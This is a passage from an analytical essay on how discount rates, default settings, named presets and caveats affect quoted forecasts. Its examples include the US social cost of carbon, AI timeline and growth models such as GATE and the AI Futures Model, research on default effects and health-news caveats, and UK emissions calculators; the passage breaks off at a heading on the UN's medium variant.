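The 2023 increase is different because EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) changed the models as well as the settings. It replaced the projections of population, income and emissions, the climate model, and the damage estimates. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) complained that the agency never explained how much each change contributed to the increase. The article pointed out that EPA assumed less than a third of the emissions in the earlier projections, yet its figure for 2050 was $310 instead of $85.

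The published numbers allow a rough split, because both sets include a figure for 2.5%:

| Change | From | To | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate cut from 3% to 2.5%, old models** | $51 | $76 | 1.5 |
| **New models and projections, rate held at 2.5%** | $76 | $120 | 1.6 |
| **Rate cut from 2.5% to 2%, new models** | $120 | $190 | 1.6 |

On this split, the lower rate multiplied the central figure by about 2.4 and everything else multiplied it by 1.6. The rate may have mattered even more, because part of the middle step is probably also due to discounting. EPA's rates start at the stated level and decline over time, while the earlier rates stayed constant.

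*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022), a study from outside the government, had estimated $185 a tonne at a 2% discount rate. This only weakly confirms EPA's $190, because the agency took its projections, its discounting method and one of its three damage models from the same research programme.

In May 2025 the second Trump administration stopped maintaining a common dollar value for emissions. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a memo from the White House office that reviews regulations, Clark (2025) told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their cases. Clark called the uncertainties, including the choice of discount rate, too great. That concern is reasonable, but a total that includes a rule's dollar costs and no dollar value for the emissions it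 prevents counts that benefit as zero.

### Were these figures tuned?

The official record shows which settings changed and what the changes did, but it doesn't establish that anyone chose a setting to get a particular number. Each administration gave reasons for its choices.

In 2017, a presidential order directed agencies to follow the White House's 2003 general guidance on regulation, which specifies rates of 3% and 7% and focuses on effects within the United States. But the guidance also says that agencies might add a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, and in 2015 the White House budget office had said that 7% was not appropriate for such rules. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group that opposed the change, called the two new settings "manipulations" that hid about 98% of the expected damage. The 98% figure is correct, since $1 is 2% of $50, but it doesn't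 show what the officials intended.

Opponents of the higher figures made the opposite accusation. Texas officials told GAO that counting worldwide damage had made an Obama-era rule on power stations look worthwhile when it might not have benefited the United States on balance. The working group answered that emissions do harm wherever they come from, that damage abroad affects Americans through trade and migration, and that no country can solve the problem alone.

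Whether to count harm to foreigners, and how much weight to give people born in 2100, are partly ethical questions that measurement cannot settle. It is therefore nearly impossible to prove that someone chose these settings to get a wanted result, even when it is easy to suspect. EPRI (2021), a research organisation for the electricity industry, attributed the "political instability" of the estimates across administrations to the way the government had produced them. It wanted a formal scientific review, which could help with the models but would not settle whose losses to count.

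### Pindyck's critique

In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argues that the problem lies in the models themselves, which a modeller can use to get "almost any result one desires". Changing the discount rate alone is probably enough to move any of the government's three models from a few dollars a tonne to several hundred. William Nordhaus published an estimate of $11, while Nicholas Stern's review for the British government implied more than $200. They used different models, but Pindyck attributes most of the difference to their discount rates. He says that people hardly need a model once they agree on a rate.

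Pindyck doesn't think Monte Carlo simulation, a common way to handle uncertain inputs, helps when nobody knows what ranges to draw from. In earlier work, he gave three plausible distributions for future warming the same mean and variance, and they still implied very different amounts that society should pay to prevent the warming.

The equations can be as arbitrary as the inputs. Nordhaus's model reduces economic output by a formula based on the square of the temperature rise, and Pindyck sees no theory or data that favours a square over a cube. Suppose that 2°C of warming costs 2% of output, and that output is multiplied by 1/(1 + *aT*²), where *T* is the warming in degrees. A rise of 5°C then costs 11% of output. If *T*³ replaces *T*² and the loss at 2°C is still 2%, the 5°C rise costs 24%. Drawing *a* at random would not reveal that the exponent might be wrong.

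Pindyck also complains that a complicated computer model makes an opinion look like science. He proposes asking experts directly how likely catastrophes are. They might give a 20% chance to a 10% fall in world output, a 10% chance to a 30% fall, and a 5% chance to a 50% fall. An economist would then calculate what avoiding those losses is worth today and divide that by the cut in emissions needed to avoid them.

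Defenders of the models reply that experts already have models in their heads, and that it's better to write them down where others can check them. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the 2023 version of Nordhaus's model, calls such models "ideally suited" to the job because they are comprehensive and internally consistent. It puts the social cost of carbon at $66 a tonne if current policies continue and $50 under the model's optimal policy.

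Pindyck's own proposal is also a model, although a very short one, and he acknowledges that its answer still depends on the discount rate. Someone who wanted a high figure could still choose a low rate or high probabilities of catastrophe. The advantage is that a reader could find every such choice on one page.

The official record also suggests that Pindyck went too far in calling the choice of model almost a distraction. In 2013 the working group adopted new versions of its three models without changing the discount rates, and the central figure rose from $21 to $33. Ten years later, EPA's new models raised the cost by a similar proportion. Each change had about the same effect as cutting the discount rate by half a percentage point. But Pindyck is right that the full range of rates matters more, since going from 5% to 2.5% multiplied the 2021 figures by more than five.

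A forecast can reasonably depend on a disputed input. For example, how much to spend now on preventing harm in a century depends on how much one cares about people living then. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a statistical analysis of published estimates, measures the effect of the "pure rate of time preference", the part of the discount rate that reflects caring less about the future simply because it is later. Raising this rate by one percentage point lowers the estimated social cost of carbon by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A model that shows this dependence is useful, but quoting one figure without the rate that produced it is harmful.

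### Has anyone tuned an AI forecast?

There appears to be no documented case of someone secretly tuning one of the public AI forecasting models to argue for short or long timelines, or for or against explosive growth. The worry rests on analogy with cases like the social cost of carbon.

People have published many runs with unusual settings, but they disclosed what they changed. Convergence Analysis got a median forecast of 2076 from the Direct Approach model and reported the slowdown factor that produced it. On their podcast, Benzell and Fradkin described looking for GATE's most pessimistic settings. These examples are only weak evidence that undisclosed tuning is rare, because a screenshot without its settings looks the same whether or not someone tuned the model.

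Like the models used to price carbon, AI forecasting models have a few very uncertain inputs with large effects, and many people who use them want others to believe that AI is coming soon, or that it isn't. But no law requires agencies to use the date of the Automated Coder in their calculations, so there is less to gain from changing that date than from changing the price of carbon. AI forecasts can also be checked sooner. An assumption about growth in computing power can look wrong within two years, while nobody alive today will be able to check climate damage estimates for 2200.

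Kokotajlo gave a good example of open tuning in a 2023 comment on the release of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. He suggested that readers try to make the model match their own expectations and see how hard that was. He then did so himself, using a story about the future of AI that he had written almost two years earlier.

Kokotajlo told readers to load the preset with Davidson's best guesses and then change some of the settings. The main change was to lower the computation needed for AGI from 10^36 operations to 3 × 10^29. Two others were optional. One doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better. The other cut the gap between the computation needed for 20% automation and for full automation from a factor of 10,000 to 100, because he thought a lower requirement probably meant a smaller gap too. In the resulting forecast, AI automated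 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and an explosive takeoff followed in mid-2028, roughly when Kokotajlo had expected it.

Anyone could repeat this run, undo one change, or reject the reason for it. The requirement of 3 × 10^29 was the median he had in mind when he wrote the story, not a number he had searched for. But because the model and the story start from the same assumption about how much computation AGI needs, the match between them isn't much evidence that either is right.

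### How to test a quoted run

A reader who sees a surprising forecast from an interactive model should first find out its settings and restore the defaults. In the invented model, this changes the forecast from 3.1 years to 6.7, so the person who chose the settings had cut the default wait by more than half. If that person won't share the settings, the reader can't check anything else and has little reason to take the number seriously.

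The next step is to restore the changed values one at a time, leaving the others as the person set them. From the 3.1-year run, restoring the gap adds 1.5 years, while restoring either growth rate adds about 0.6. The gap is therefore the input that most needs justifying. These separate effects add up to only 2.7 of the 3.6 years between the two runs because, as in the Full Takeoff Model, each fast value saves less time when the others are already fast.

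The reader can also ask the person how likely it is that all the changed values are right together, and why. A low probability doesn't prove tuning, because even the middle run in the example has only a 22% chance of having all three inputs exactly right. In a model with 33 such inputs, that chance would be about one in 20 million. It's more useful to ask how likely a result at least as extreme would be. In the example, the chance of a wait of 3.1 years or less is still 0.8%, but the chance of 6.7 years or less is 63%.

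Finally, the reader should look at the full range of results. With the same probabilities, the middle 80% of outcomes in the example runs from 4.4 to 8.9 years. Results of 3.1 and 16 years are both possible, but neither is a fair summary of the range.

Some of these tests are easy to apply to the $1 carbon figure because its settings are public. Returning the discount rate to 3% raises the figure to $7, and counting worldwide damage as well raises it to $50. EPA notes that its analyses during the first Trump administration included results with worldwide damage and with a 2.5% rate. But GAO found that such extra results were not the basis for the proposed rules.

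These tests show how much a reader would have to accept to agree with the forecast, but they cannot establish a motive. Someone may sincerely believe all three fast values, in which case 3.1 years is that person's forecast.

### Reporting every defensible setting

Readers wouldn't have to do this work if authors reported the results for every reasonable combination of settings. Sara Steegen and three colleagues proposed this approach, called multiverse analysis, for psychology in 2016. Psychologists analysing an experiment must decide whom to exclude, how to group participants and what to adjust for. Different reasonable decisions can give different results, so a multiverse analysis lists the options for each decision, runs every combination and reports all the results.

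The invented forecasting model has 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, combinations. Some pairs of growth rates have the same sum, so a small table can hold all the answers in years:

| | Total growth 0.5 (1 way) | Total growth 0.7 (2 ways) | Total growth 0.9 (3 ways) | Total growth 1.1 (2 ways) | Total growth 1.3 (1 way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap of 4** | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| **Gap of 6** | 12.0 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
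| **Gap of 8** | 16.0 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Seven of the 27 combinations give less than five years, 16 give between five and ten, and four give more than ten. If someone quotes 3.1 or 16 years, readers can see from the table that the figure is an extreme.

Unlike a Monte Carlo simulation, a multiverse analysis doesn't need a probability for each value, which avoids part of Pindyck's objection. It can vary the equations as well as the numbers. But the share of combinations that produce a result isn't the probability of that result. Four of the 27 combinations, or 15%, give a wait longer than ten years, while the 20% and 60% weights used earlier give such a wait only an 8% chance.

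Whoever decides which values are defensible can also tune that decision to get the forecast they want. Adding a gap of 10 to the list would create nine more combinations, six of them above ten years. The proportion of runs above ten years would rise from 15% to 28% without any new evidence about AI.

A large model also has too many combinations of settings to run them all. With three values for each of 33 parameters, there are more than five million billion. The model's makers would have to vary only the few inputs that matter most, or run a random sample of combinations.

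In 2023 EPA did something similar on a small scale, combining three models of climate damage with three discount rates to produce nine distributions of the cost of a tonne. To keep the number of estimates manageable, it averaged across the damage models and recommended three figures. Earlier, the working group had published four figures and urged agencies to consider them all. According to GAO, Canada adopted the group's approach but chose to use mainly the central estimate at a 3% discount rate. Officials who need a single number will often pick one from a range, even when asked not to.

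### Defaults can be tuned before release

Restoring the defaults returns a reader to the modellers' own choices, which may also be tuned. Modellers see results long before the public does. They look for mistakes and reconsider doubtful inputs if a first version gives an implausible date, but are less likely to do so if it gives the date they expected. A team that stops when the output seems right can unintentionally end up with defaults that reproduce its original opinion.

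A default may be only loosely based on evidence, as the climate working group's central rate of 3% was. Pindyck describes the rate as a middle value that the members "could all live with", and the group never claimed it was correct. A committee can just as easily agree on such a number because its members want the forecast it produces as because the evidence supports it.

Adjusting a model after seeing its output is sometimes justified. When Davidson threw out runs in which AI had already automated more of the economy than it really had, he was correcting the model against known facts. But a modeller who changes a growth rate because 2031 feels too late is adjusting the forecast to match an opinion about what it is supposed to predict. GATE's developers gave a similar reason for leaving its add-ons off by default.

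The choice of equation can affect a forecast in ways that are harder to see than the effect of any slider. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* included a version in which each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings will take less than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so a harder milestone can't push the date past that limit. A Reddit user demonstrated the problem in 2025 by setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The model's median date for a superhuman coder moved later, to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

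The 15-nanosecond setting was a stress test. Nobody believed it, and the user didn't offer the result as a forecast. The test revealed something that sensible settings would have hidden by producing plausible dates.

A reader usually can't find out how many versions a team tried before release. A dated source for each default helps, especially if the source is older than the model, because its authors can't have picked the number for its effect on the forecast. A team could go further by writing down its inputs and reasons before first running the model, then publishing the first result and every later change. The AI Futures Project already explains many of its changes between versions, but those explanations begin with the first public version, after the team had seen the model's results.

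## Do labels and disclaimers stop a default from being quoted as the forecast?

GATE and the AI Futures Model both had accurate notices, but writers left them out when quoting the default results. Epoch AI's notice that GATE's results were not its own forecasts was easy to miss. On the current documentation page it follows several thousand words of equations, though an earlier version put it sooner, in advice on using the playground. In the launch post, Epoch AI listed three results under headings such as "Massive economic growth" and waited until near the end to advise against reading them as precise predictions.

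The warning most relevant to the 23% figure for 2027 is even harder to find. Epoch AI explains in a list of questions near the bottom of the documentation that investment early in a simulation can be quite different from actual investment today. The 23% figure depends on such a difference, so a sentence about it beside the growth chart would have helped readers more than a general remark about forecasts.

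Moving a notice closer to the number may not be enough, though. The AI Futures notice naming Lifland was on the same page as the dates, but four newspapers still treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

### Telling people about a default

Psychologists have tested whether defaults lose their influence once people know about them. Many expected them to. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

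In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Some options were already selected. The researchers told one group about these defaults beforehand, and told another group afterwards and let them revise their answers. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, where Loewenstein works, neither approach significantly weakened the defaults.

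Defaults on such forms can strongly affect what people choose. In an earlier trial with 132 seriously ill patients, Scott Halpern and colleagues found that 77% chose care aimed at comfort when the form preselected that option, but only 43% did when it preselected life-extending care.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) ran seven experiments on consumer choices. Disclosing a default's purpose changed how fair people thought it was, but did not reduce its effect. They argue that people don't know how to correct for the influence. A default makes people think mostly about reasons to choose it, even after they have been told its purpose.

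In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) used real money to test whether explaining a default weakens its effect. About 450 people in a laboratory decided how much to give towards cutting carbon emissions. One group saw no default. The other four saw a default contribution, and three of those also learned that it might influence them, what it was for, or both. The default raised contributions, and none of the three explanations significantly changed its effect.

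The lack of a significant difference does not rule out an effect of disclosure. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 90 people. Even if two groups of that size gave the same average amount, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.3 standard deviations in each direction. Disclosure could therefore have removed a good part of a typical default effect, which Jachimowicz and colleagues put at 0.68 standard deviations, without the experiment detecting it.

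Other studies support the same conclusion, however. *Defaults at Work*, a paper on a field experiment with standing desks, cites several in which disclosing a nudge's presence, mechanism or goal did not significantly weaken it. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) even found that people complied more with online defaults when whoever set them volunteered this information. Openness may make the person setting a default seem more trustworthy.

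Most of this research comes from people who want defaults to keep working after disclosure. In the American Marketing Association's *Managing defaults*, Steffel and her co-authors ask whether a default meant to encourage organ donation or saving can be made transparent without losing its effect. A default that stays effective is good news for them but discouraging for a forecasting group trying to stop people from adopting its opening values.

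The experiments test the notices on forecasting tools only indirectly. Participants learned that someone was trying to influence their choice, whereas Epoch AI told readers that it did not believe a result, which is a stronger reason to disregard that result. It would be cheap to show people a model's default forecast with and without such a notice and then ask them what its makers predict, but nobody appears to have done so.

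### Why a notice can leave the causes in place

Two of the main explanations for default effects are implied endorsement and effort. A notice may do little about either.

Telling visitors that Lifland chose the parameters confirms that an expert recommends them. Epoch AI's notice denied endorsement of the results but not of the default inputs, which the same documentation justifies one by one, often with references. For example, GATE's value for how easily work on one task can replace work on another comes from a published range of estimates for the whole economy. A reader who finds such reasons convincing may not see why the output deserves less trust. Epoch AI's wording doesn't help, because it distinguishes the model's "predictions" from Epoch AI's "forecasts", and most people use those words interchangeably.

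A notice also doesn't make a better number easier to find. A reporter who learns that 23% isn't Epoch AI's forecast still needs a figure for the article. Epoch AI's documentation gives no alternative, and neither does the article in which Potlogea and Ho call the result extremely unlikely, so it is easiest to quote the 23% anyway.

The AI Futures Project's launch post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gave Lifland's overall median alongside the model's output and directed readers to a separate forecast page for results. But the opening display on the main page showed the model's date. A line next to that date reading "Lifland's own median is mid-2032" would have been more useful than any warning about how to interpret the model, because it would have named the author and given reporters something better to copy.

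### Do caveats reach the news?

Even a reader who understands a caveat may not pass it on. The best evidence about this comes from health journalism, where researchers can compare a scientific paper, its press release and the resulting news stories.

Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories about the same studies. A third of the press releases that they could assess for causal claims made stronger claims than the paper supported. When a press release made exaggerated causal claims, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The figures were 58% and 17% for exaggerated advice to readers, and 86% and 10% for animal findings presented as if they applied to people.

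These correlations suggest that many of the errors people blame on reporters begin with the institution announcing the research, although some studies may just be easier for both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Exaggerated press releases got little or no more coverage than accurate ones.

Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) followed up with a randomised trial, *Claims of Causality in Health News*. Nine press offices at journals, universities and funders supplied 312 press releases. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive one of two changes, both or neither. One change matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, and the other added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.

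Press offices could refuse the suggested changes, and some wrote cautiously without being asked. The researchers therefore analysed the results twice, first by what each press release had been assigned and then by what it actually contained:

| Share of news with this feature | Assigned the change | Not assigned it | Press release had the feature | Press release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline matched the evidence** | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
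| **Main claim matched the evidence** | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| **Statement or caveat about cause and effect** | 15% | 10% | 20% | 0% |

Only the first two columns of figures are a randomised comparison. The three differences between them are small, and only the one for headlines was statistically reliable. The last two columns show larger differences, but press releases whose authors accepted the changes may have differed in other ways.

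The bottom row matters most for forecasting tools. When a press release had no caveat, journalists almost never added one. When it had one, about four out of five news stories left it out. Headlines and main claims followed the press release much more often. So a condition on a result is more likely to be reported if it is part of the main claim than if it is in a separate warning.

The trial found no sign that cautious main claims reduced coverage, as 55% of press releases got into the news both with and without that assigned change. The share was 53% for releases assigned a caveat and 56% for the rest. The same might not hold for AI forecasts, because health reporters may be more used to such caveats than someone writing a quick story about superintelligence.

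### Writing the announcement

Judging by evidence from health news, the unconditional "30% annual growth" in Epoch AI's announcement on X probably had more effect on how the model was quoted than the long section on limitations in the technical paper did.

A better announcement would have led with a result that Epoch AI was willing to defend, such as that growth in GATE speeds up sharply well before AI can do every task. If Epoch AI wanted to include a number, it could have put the condition first: "If investors knew that AI would eventually do every job, and spent accordingly, growth could pass 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks." A writer quoting this could still drop the condition, but would have to do so deliberately.

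Model makers also leave out qualifications when they report their own results. In the launch post for the AI Futures Model, the group wrote that the new model "predicts 2032" for the superhuman coder, without saying there that the parameters were Lifland's. In the same post, the group wrote that GATE, with its median parameters, "predicts AGI in 2034". This wording mentions the settings, but "predicts" still suggests a forecast.

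Coverage of a newer tool shows which labels can stay attached to a figure when it is quoted. In September 2026 Anthropic published *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030. It has three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme, and the page repeats the scenario's name beside each main figure. In a longer disclaimer at the end, Anthropic mentions that some economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment.

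Some headlines did not mention the scenarios. The News International's *Anthropic’s new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026) presented the tool as a prediction, and Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) presented it as a warning. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) took both of its figures from the extreme scenario but left out the word "extreme".

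But all three outlets indicated in their summaries or opening lines that there was more than one possible outcome. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) attached its figures to particular scenarios, and Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, an article for Axios, included a chart with all the scenarios labelled. Five articles are not a representative sample, but journalists seem more likely to repeat a name that readers need to tell results apart than a notice about how to read a single result.

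Naming a scenario doesn't prevent every mistake. Euronews' summary describes a scenario in which GDP "grows 15% a year", but Anthropic wrote that growth *reaches* 15%. In the Axios chart, the extreme scenario takes GDP from about $31.0 trillion in January 2026 to $44.4 trillion in January 2030, an average of 9.4% a year. Readers need to know whether a growth rate is an average or a level that growth eventually reaches, as well as which scenario it belongs to.

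### Attaching the settings to the result

A notice beside a chart is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the chart alone. One remedy is to put the preset's name inside the image, close to the line. For the AI Futures Model's original display, the label could have been "Eli Lifland's median parameters, single run, December 2025". Someone could still crop out the label or redraw the chart without it, but they would no longer lose the attribution by accident when copying the image.

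A link can store every parameter value in its web address, so that anyone who opens it sees the same run. When Kokotajlo published his version of the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, he listed the changes for readers to enter themselves, but a link could have entered them automatically.

Such a link should store all the values and the version of the model, not just the values the user changed. Suppose someone had changed one parameter of the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and shared a link containing only that change. After January, the link would have combined the change with Kokotajlo's defaults instead of Lifland's and shown a different date without warning. Links also stop working when the tool disappears, as GATE's playground did, so the makers need to archive the code.

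Another option is to replace the single line with results from many runs that use different inputs. Readers are then less likely to mistake one year for a confident prediction, and the approach works well if the main problem is uncertainty about the inputs. Epoch AI could have tried this, since it published ranges for many of GATE's inputs. But GATE sometimes fails to find the best investment path, particularly with unusual settings, and an automatic simulation would have to detect and discard those runs.

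Showing a spread of results would not have fixed GATE's main problem. If every run has a planner who knows the future and invests trillions immediately, the whole spread may be implausible. Showing it could even make the result look more trustworthy, because readers would assume the range covered everything Epoch AI was unsure about. Writers can also quote only one end of a range, as Euronews did with Anthropic's scenarios.

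The makers could also put a sentence next to the chart that readers can copy and that updates when the settings change. An ordinary reference is not enough. For example, the one under the growth chart in AI Frontiers, "Epoch AI (2025)", identifies the publisher but not the settings.

Existing tools offer some of these features. The AI Futures Project has a "Share Forecast" button on its home page, and its model can run Monte Carlo simulations. Anthropic's page includes named scenarios and a version number, 1.0, but the number appears only in the disclaimer at the bottom. Neither that page nor GATE's documentation provides a ready-made sentence for quoting a run.

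### Rewriting "GATE predicts 23% growth in 2027"

A full version of the claim might read:

In a single run with default settings, the March 2025 version of Epoch AI's GATE model gives 23% growth in world output for 2027. Two of the model's developers consider that figure extremely unlikely.

Each part prevents a particular mistake:

| Part of the sentence | What readers might otherwise assume |
|---|---|
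| **"a single run"** | That 23% is the median of many simulations |
| **"default settings"** | That the result holds whatever the inputs, or that the optional restraints on growth were on |
| **"March 2025 version"** | That a later version would give the same figure |
| **"Epoch AI's GATE model"** | That the number is a survey result or somebody's personal estimate |
| **"world output"** | That the figure is for the United States |
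| **"two of its developers consider extremely unlikely"** | That the makers expect it to happen |

Even this sentence doesn't give readers everything they need to reproduce the run, because Epoch AI published conflicting values for some inputs. They would also need a link to a file of the exact settings.

Researchers already write this way when they have the space. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives Epoch AI's default result and explains in the next sentence that the inputs extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the staff's overall view.

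Space alone doesn't guarantee that a table will show what a forecast depends on. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a longer version of Cunningham's table, includes in GATE's row the $25 trillion that the planner would invest in 2025. But the row presents the investment as a separate finding and doesn't connect it to the "+30%" growth figure, which depends on spending of that kind.

The full sentence has 34 words and the original has six, so few journalists would use the full one in the middle of a story, and no headline writer would. A 16-word version keeps the most important parts: "GATE's default run gives 23% growth in 2027, which two of its developers consider extremely unlikely."

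Someone may cut that too, most likely at the comma. That would leave "GATE's default run gives 23% growth in 2027", which is still better than the original because it doesn't present the figure as anyone's prediction. But many readers won't know what a default run is. If only one qualification can be kept, it should be the developers' doubt, and it is safest at the start, as in the seven-word sentence "GATE's developers doubt its 23% growth figure".

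The most important qualification is different for other models. A reporter covering the AI Futures Model in January most needed to know whose parameters had produced the date. "Lifland's settings give 2032" would have fitted in a headline, but an editor who wanted a story about Kokotajlo might not have printed it.

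## Do several named presets work better than one default?

Most journalists who covered Anthropic's economic model made clear that it had more than one scenario. Other tools offer a similar choice through presets, which are complete sets of parameter values that a visitor can load with one click. A preset's name affects what a visitor learns from it.

### Naming by stance, person or organisation

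The Full Takeoff Model's website had presets called Best Guess, Aggressive and Conservative. A user in an online discussion of the model, *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, said it predicted full automation in 2040 under Best Guess and in 2027 under Aggressive.

Davidson used "aggressive" for values that make takeoff faster, but some of those values delay AGI, so the name can wrongly suggest that AI comes soon. For example, suppose AI that can do 20% of tasks needs almost as much computation as AI that can do all of them. Takeoff is then short, but the weaker AI arrives late and has little time to speed up research. The site also used the name for a Monte Carlo simulation whose median was late 2033, so a writer who cites "the aggressive scenario" could mean either of two dates about six years apart.

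Visitors also cannot tell from the presets' names how likely each date is. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page from a development copy of the site, reports that 1% of runs in the main simulation reached full automation by 2025.7 and 10% by 2029.6. The Aggressive date of 2027 falls between those two, near the early edge of Davidson's range, while the Best Guess date is close to the median of 2043. Another page from the same copy, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, puts the median at 2045, so a preset's label needs to include a version as well as a name.

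The choice of preset also affects how much the other settings seem to matter. One parameter controls how much efficiency is lost when more researchers work at the same time. Changing it from 0.7 to 0.1 added five years under Best Guess but only two under Aggressive.

The AI Futures Project names its sets of parameters after people. This is the best of the three approaches for attribution, because a reporter who copies "Lifland's parameters" has already credited the right author. But a visitor who doesn't know the authors can't tell from a name whether the dates will be early or late.

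Several named presets can also make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. In August, the three authors' overall medians for the Automated Coder spanned just over two years, while Lifland's own 10th and 90th percentiles were 43 years apart. A reader who treated the three medians as low, middle and high cases would miss most of that range. The authors' estimates also aren't independent. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift than he thought the data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher.

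The UK government's 2050 Calculator, released in 2010, had presets linked to organisations. Users choose how hard the country tries to cut emissions in each sector, from level 1 (little or no effort) to level 4 (the limit of what is physically possible), and see whether total emissions fall 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2011 the government asked a panel of experts for their own pathways. The panel included people from Friends of the Earth, National Grid and the engineering firm Atkins, according to *2050 Pathways*, a page from BEIS, the department then responsible for energy.

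A user who knows these organisations can guess what each one cares about. But the government had asked for *preferred* pathways, meaning what the experts wanted to happen, not what they expected, so a user could easily mistake "National Grid's pathway" for National Grid's forecast. It is also unclear whether the pathway was the company's view or that of the employee who proposed it.

### Something still has to load first

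Adding presets doesn't remove the default unless the tool waits for the visitor to choose. The AI Futures Model has several authors but opens with Kokotajlo's values. The experiments on anchoring and implied endorsement give reason to expect that whichever set opens first will have an advantage.

One way to keep a default from being quoted as the forecast is to open with values that nobody would mistake for a recommendation. The 2050 Calculator's successor, the MacKay Carbon Calculator, has 45 inputs and starts with all of them at level 1. The UK Government's *User Guide to the MacKay Carbon Calculator* (2024) gives the result as a 35% cut in emissions by 2050, far short of the legal target of net zero, so a visitor who wants to reach the target has to change some of the inputs.

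This works because the calculator is for planning, and its opening result obviously misses a goal. A forecasting tool has no such goal, so if it opened with the slowest value for every input, some visitors would take the very late date it showed as the forecast.

Even in a planning tool, the opening values can be given a misleading name. According to the guide, level 1 "can be interpreted as 'business as usual'", though it may be more or less ambitious than that. The Global Calculator, a worldwide version, also opens on a pathway called "business as usual". SCNAT's *Global Calculator for different climate scenarios* describes it as what would happen if the world did nothing about climate change. But many countries already have climate policies, so business as usual in the ordinary sense would mean continuing them.

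Many users will also look for a more useful starting point. The MacKay calculator's menu of examples lets them set every input to level 2 or level 3, or load a net-zero pathway from a research organisation, the Energy Systems Catapult. The Chemical Engineer's *Calculating a Path to Net Zero* recommends that readers who find 45 inputs daunting start with the Catapult's pathway, which makes the Catapult's choices the default for anyone who follows the advice.

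### The pull of the middle option

People also tend to favour whichever option is in the middle, which is called the compromise effect. Itamar Simonson (1989) found in *Choice Based on Reasons* that a product gained market share when the other options made it a compromise between extremes.

In the best-known demonstration, from Simonson and Amos Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), one group chose between two cameras and another group had a third, more expensive camera to consider as well:

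| | $170 camera | $240 camera | $470 camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two cameras offered** | 50% | 50% | |
| **Three cameras offered** | 22% | 57% | 21% |

Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the $240 model rose from 50% to 72%, although neither camera had changed.

Later researchers found the compromise effect in other settings. Müller, Kroll and Vogt (2012), in *Do Real Payments Really Matter?*, found it when people had to buy what they chose. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found it when people judged the areas of rectangles, which doesn't depend on taste. This task is somewhat closer to choosing a forecast, which is also a judgement about a fact. Nobody appears to have tested the effect on the presets of a forecasting tool.

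Simonson also found that the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Reporters and policy analysts have to justify their choices, and the middle scenario is easy to defend.

The middle preset is the right one to quote if a model's makers put their best estimate there, with a faster and a slower case on either side, as Davidson did. But the makers decide which preset is in the middle. If a tool has two presets, giving 2030 and 2035, adding a third that gives 2050 makes 2035 the middle, while adding one that gives 2027 makes 2030 the middle. Someone who wanted readers to settle on a particular date could make it the middle by adding an extreme preset that few people would ever load.

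An option can also look central without being in the middle of a list. The 2050 Calculator launched in July 2010 with six pathways named after Greek letters, Alpha to Zeta. Alpha spread the effort across all sectors, while each of the others left something out, such as new nuclear plants or carbon capture. The government didn't prefer any of them. But by October, the Energy Research Partnership's *Scenario analysis* noted that Alpha "has been described as the 'central' pathway", and for that reason gave detailed results only for Alpha, including nuclear power's 32% share of electricity in 2050.

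*Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) offers a possible explanation. It argues that people may see an option as the compromise because its features are evenly balanced, even when it does not lie between the others. Alpha was the balanced option, and it was also the natural reference point because each of the other five was defined by what it lacked.

In March 2011, the UK Government's *2050 Pathways Analysis* (2011) repeated that none of its pathways was a "preferred option or a lead scenario". It replaced the six earlier pathways with a larger, numbered set, in which an updated Alpha became Pathway 1. That December, the government published four futures in a national plan for cutting emissions. Three had descriptive names, such as "Higher nuclear; less energy efficiency". The fourth came from a cost-minimising model called MARKAL, and the UK Government's *Carbon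 Plan Annex A* (2011) called it "core MARKAL", which again suggested a central case.

### The UN's medium variant

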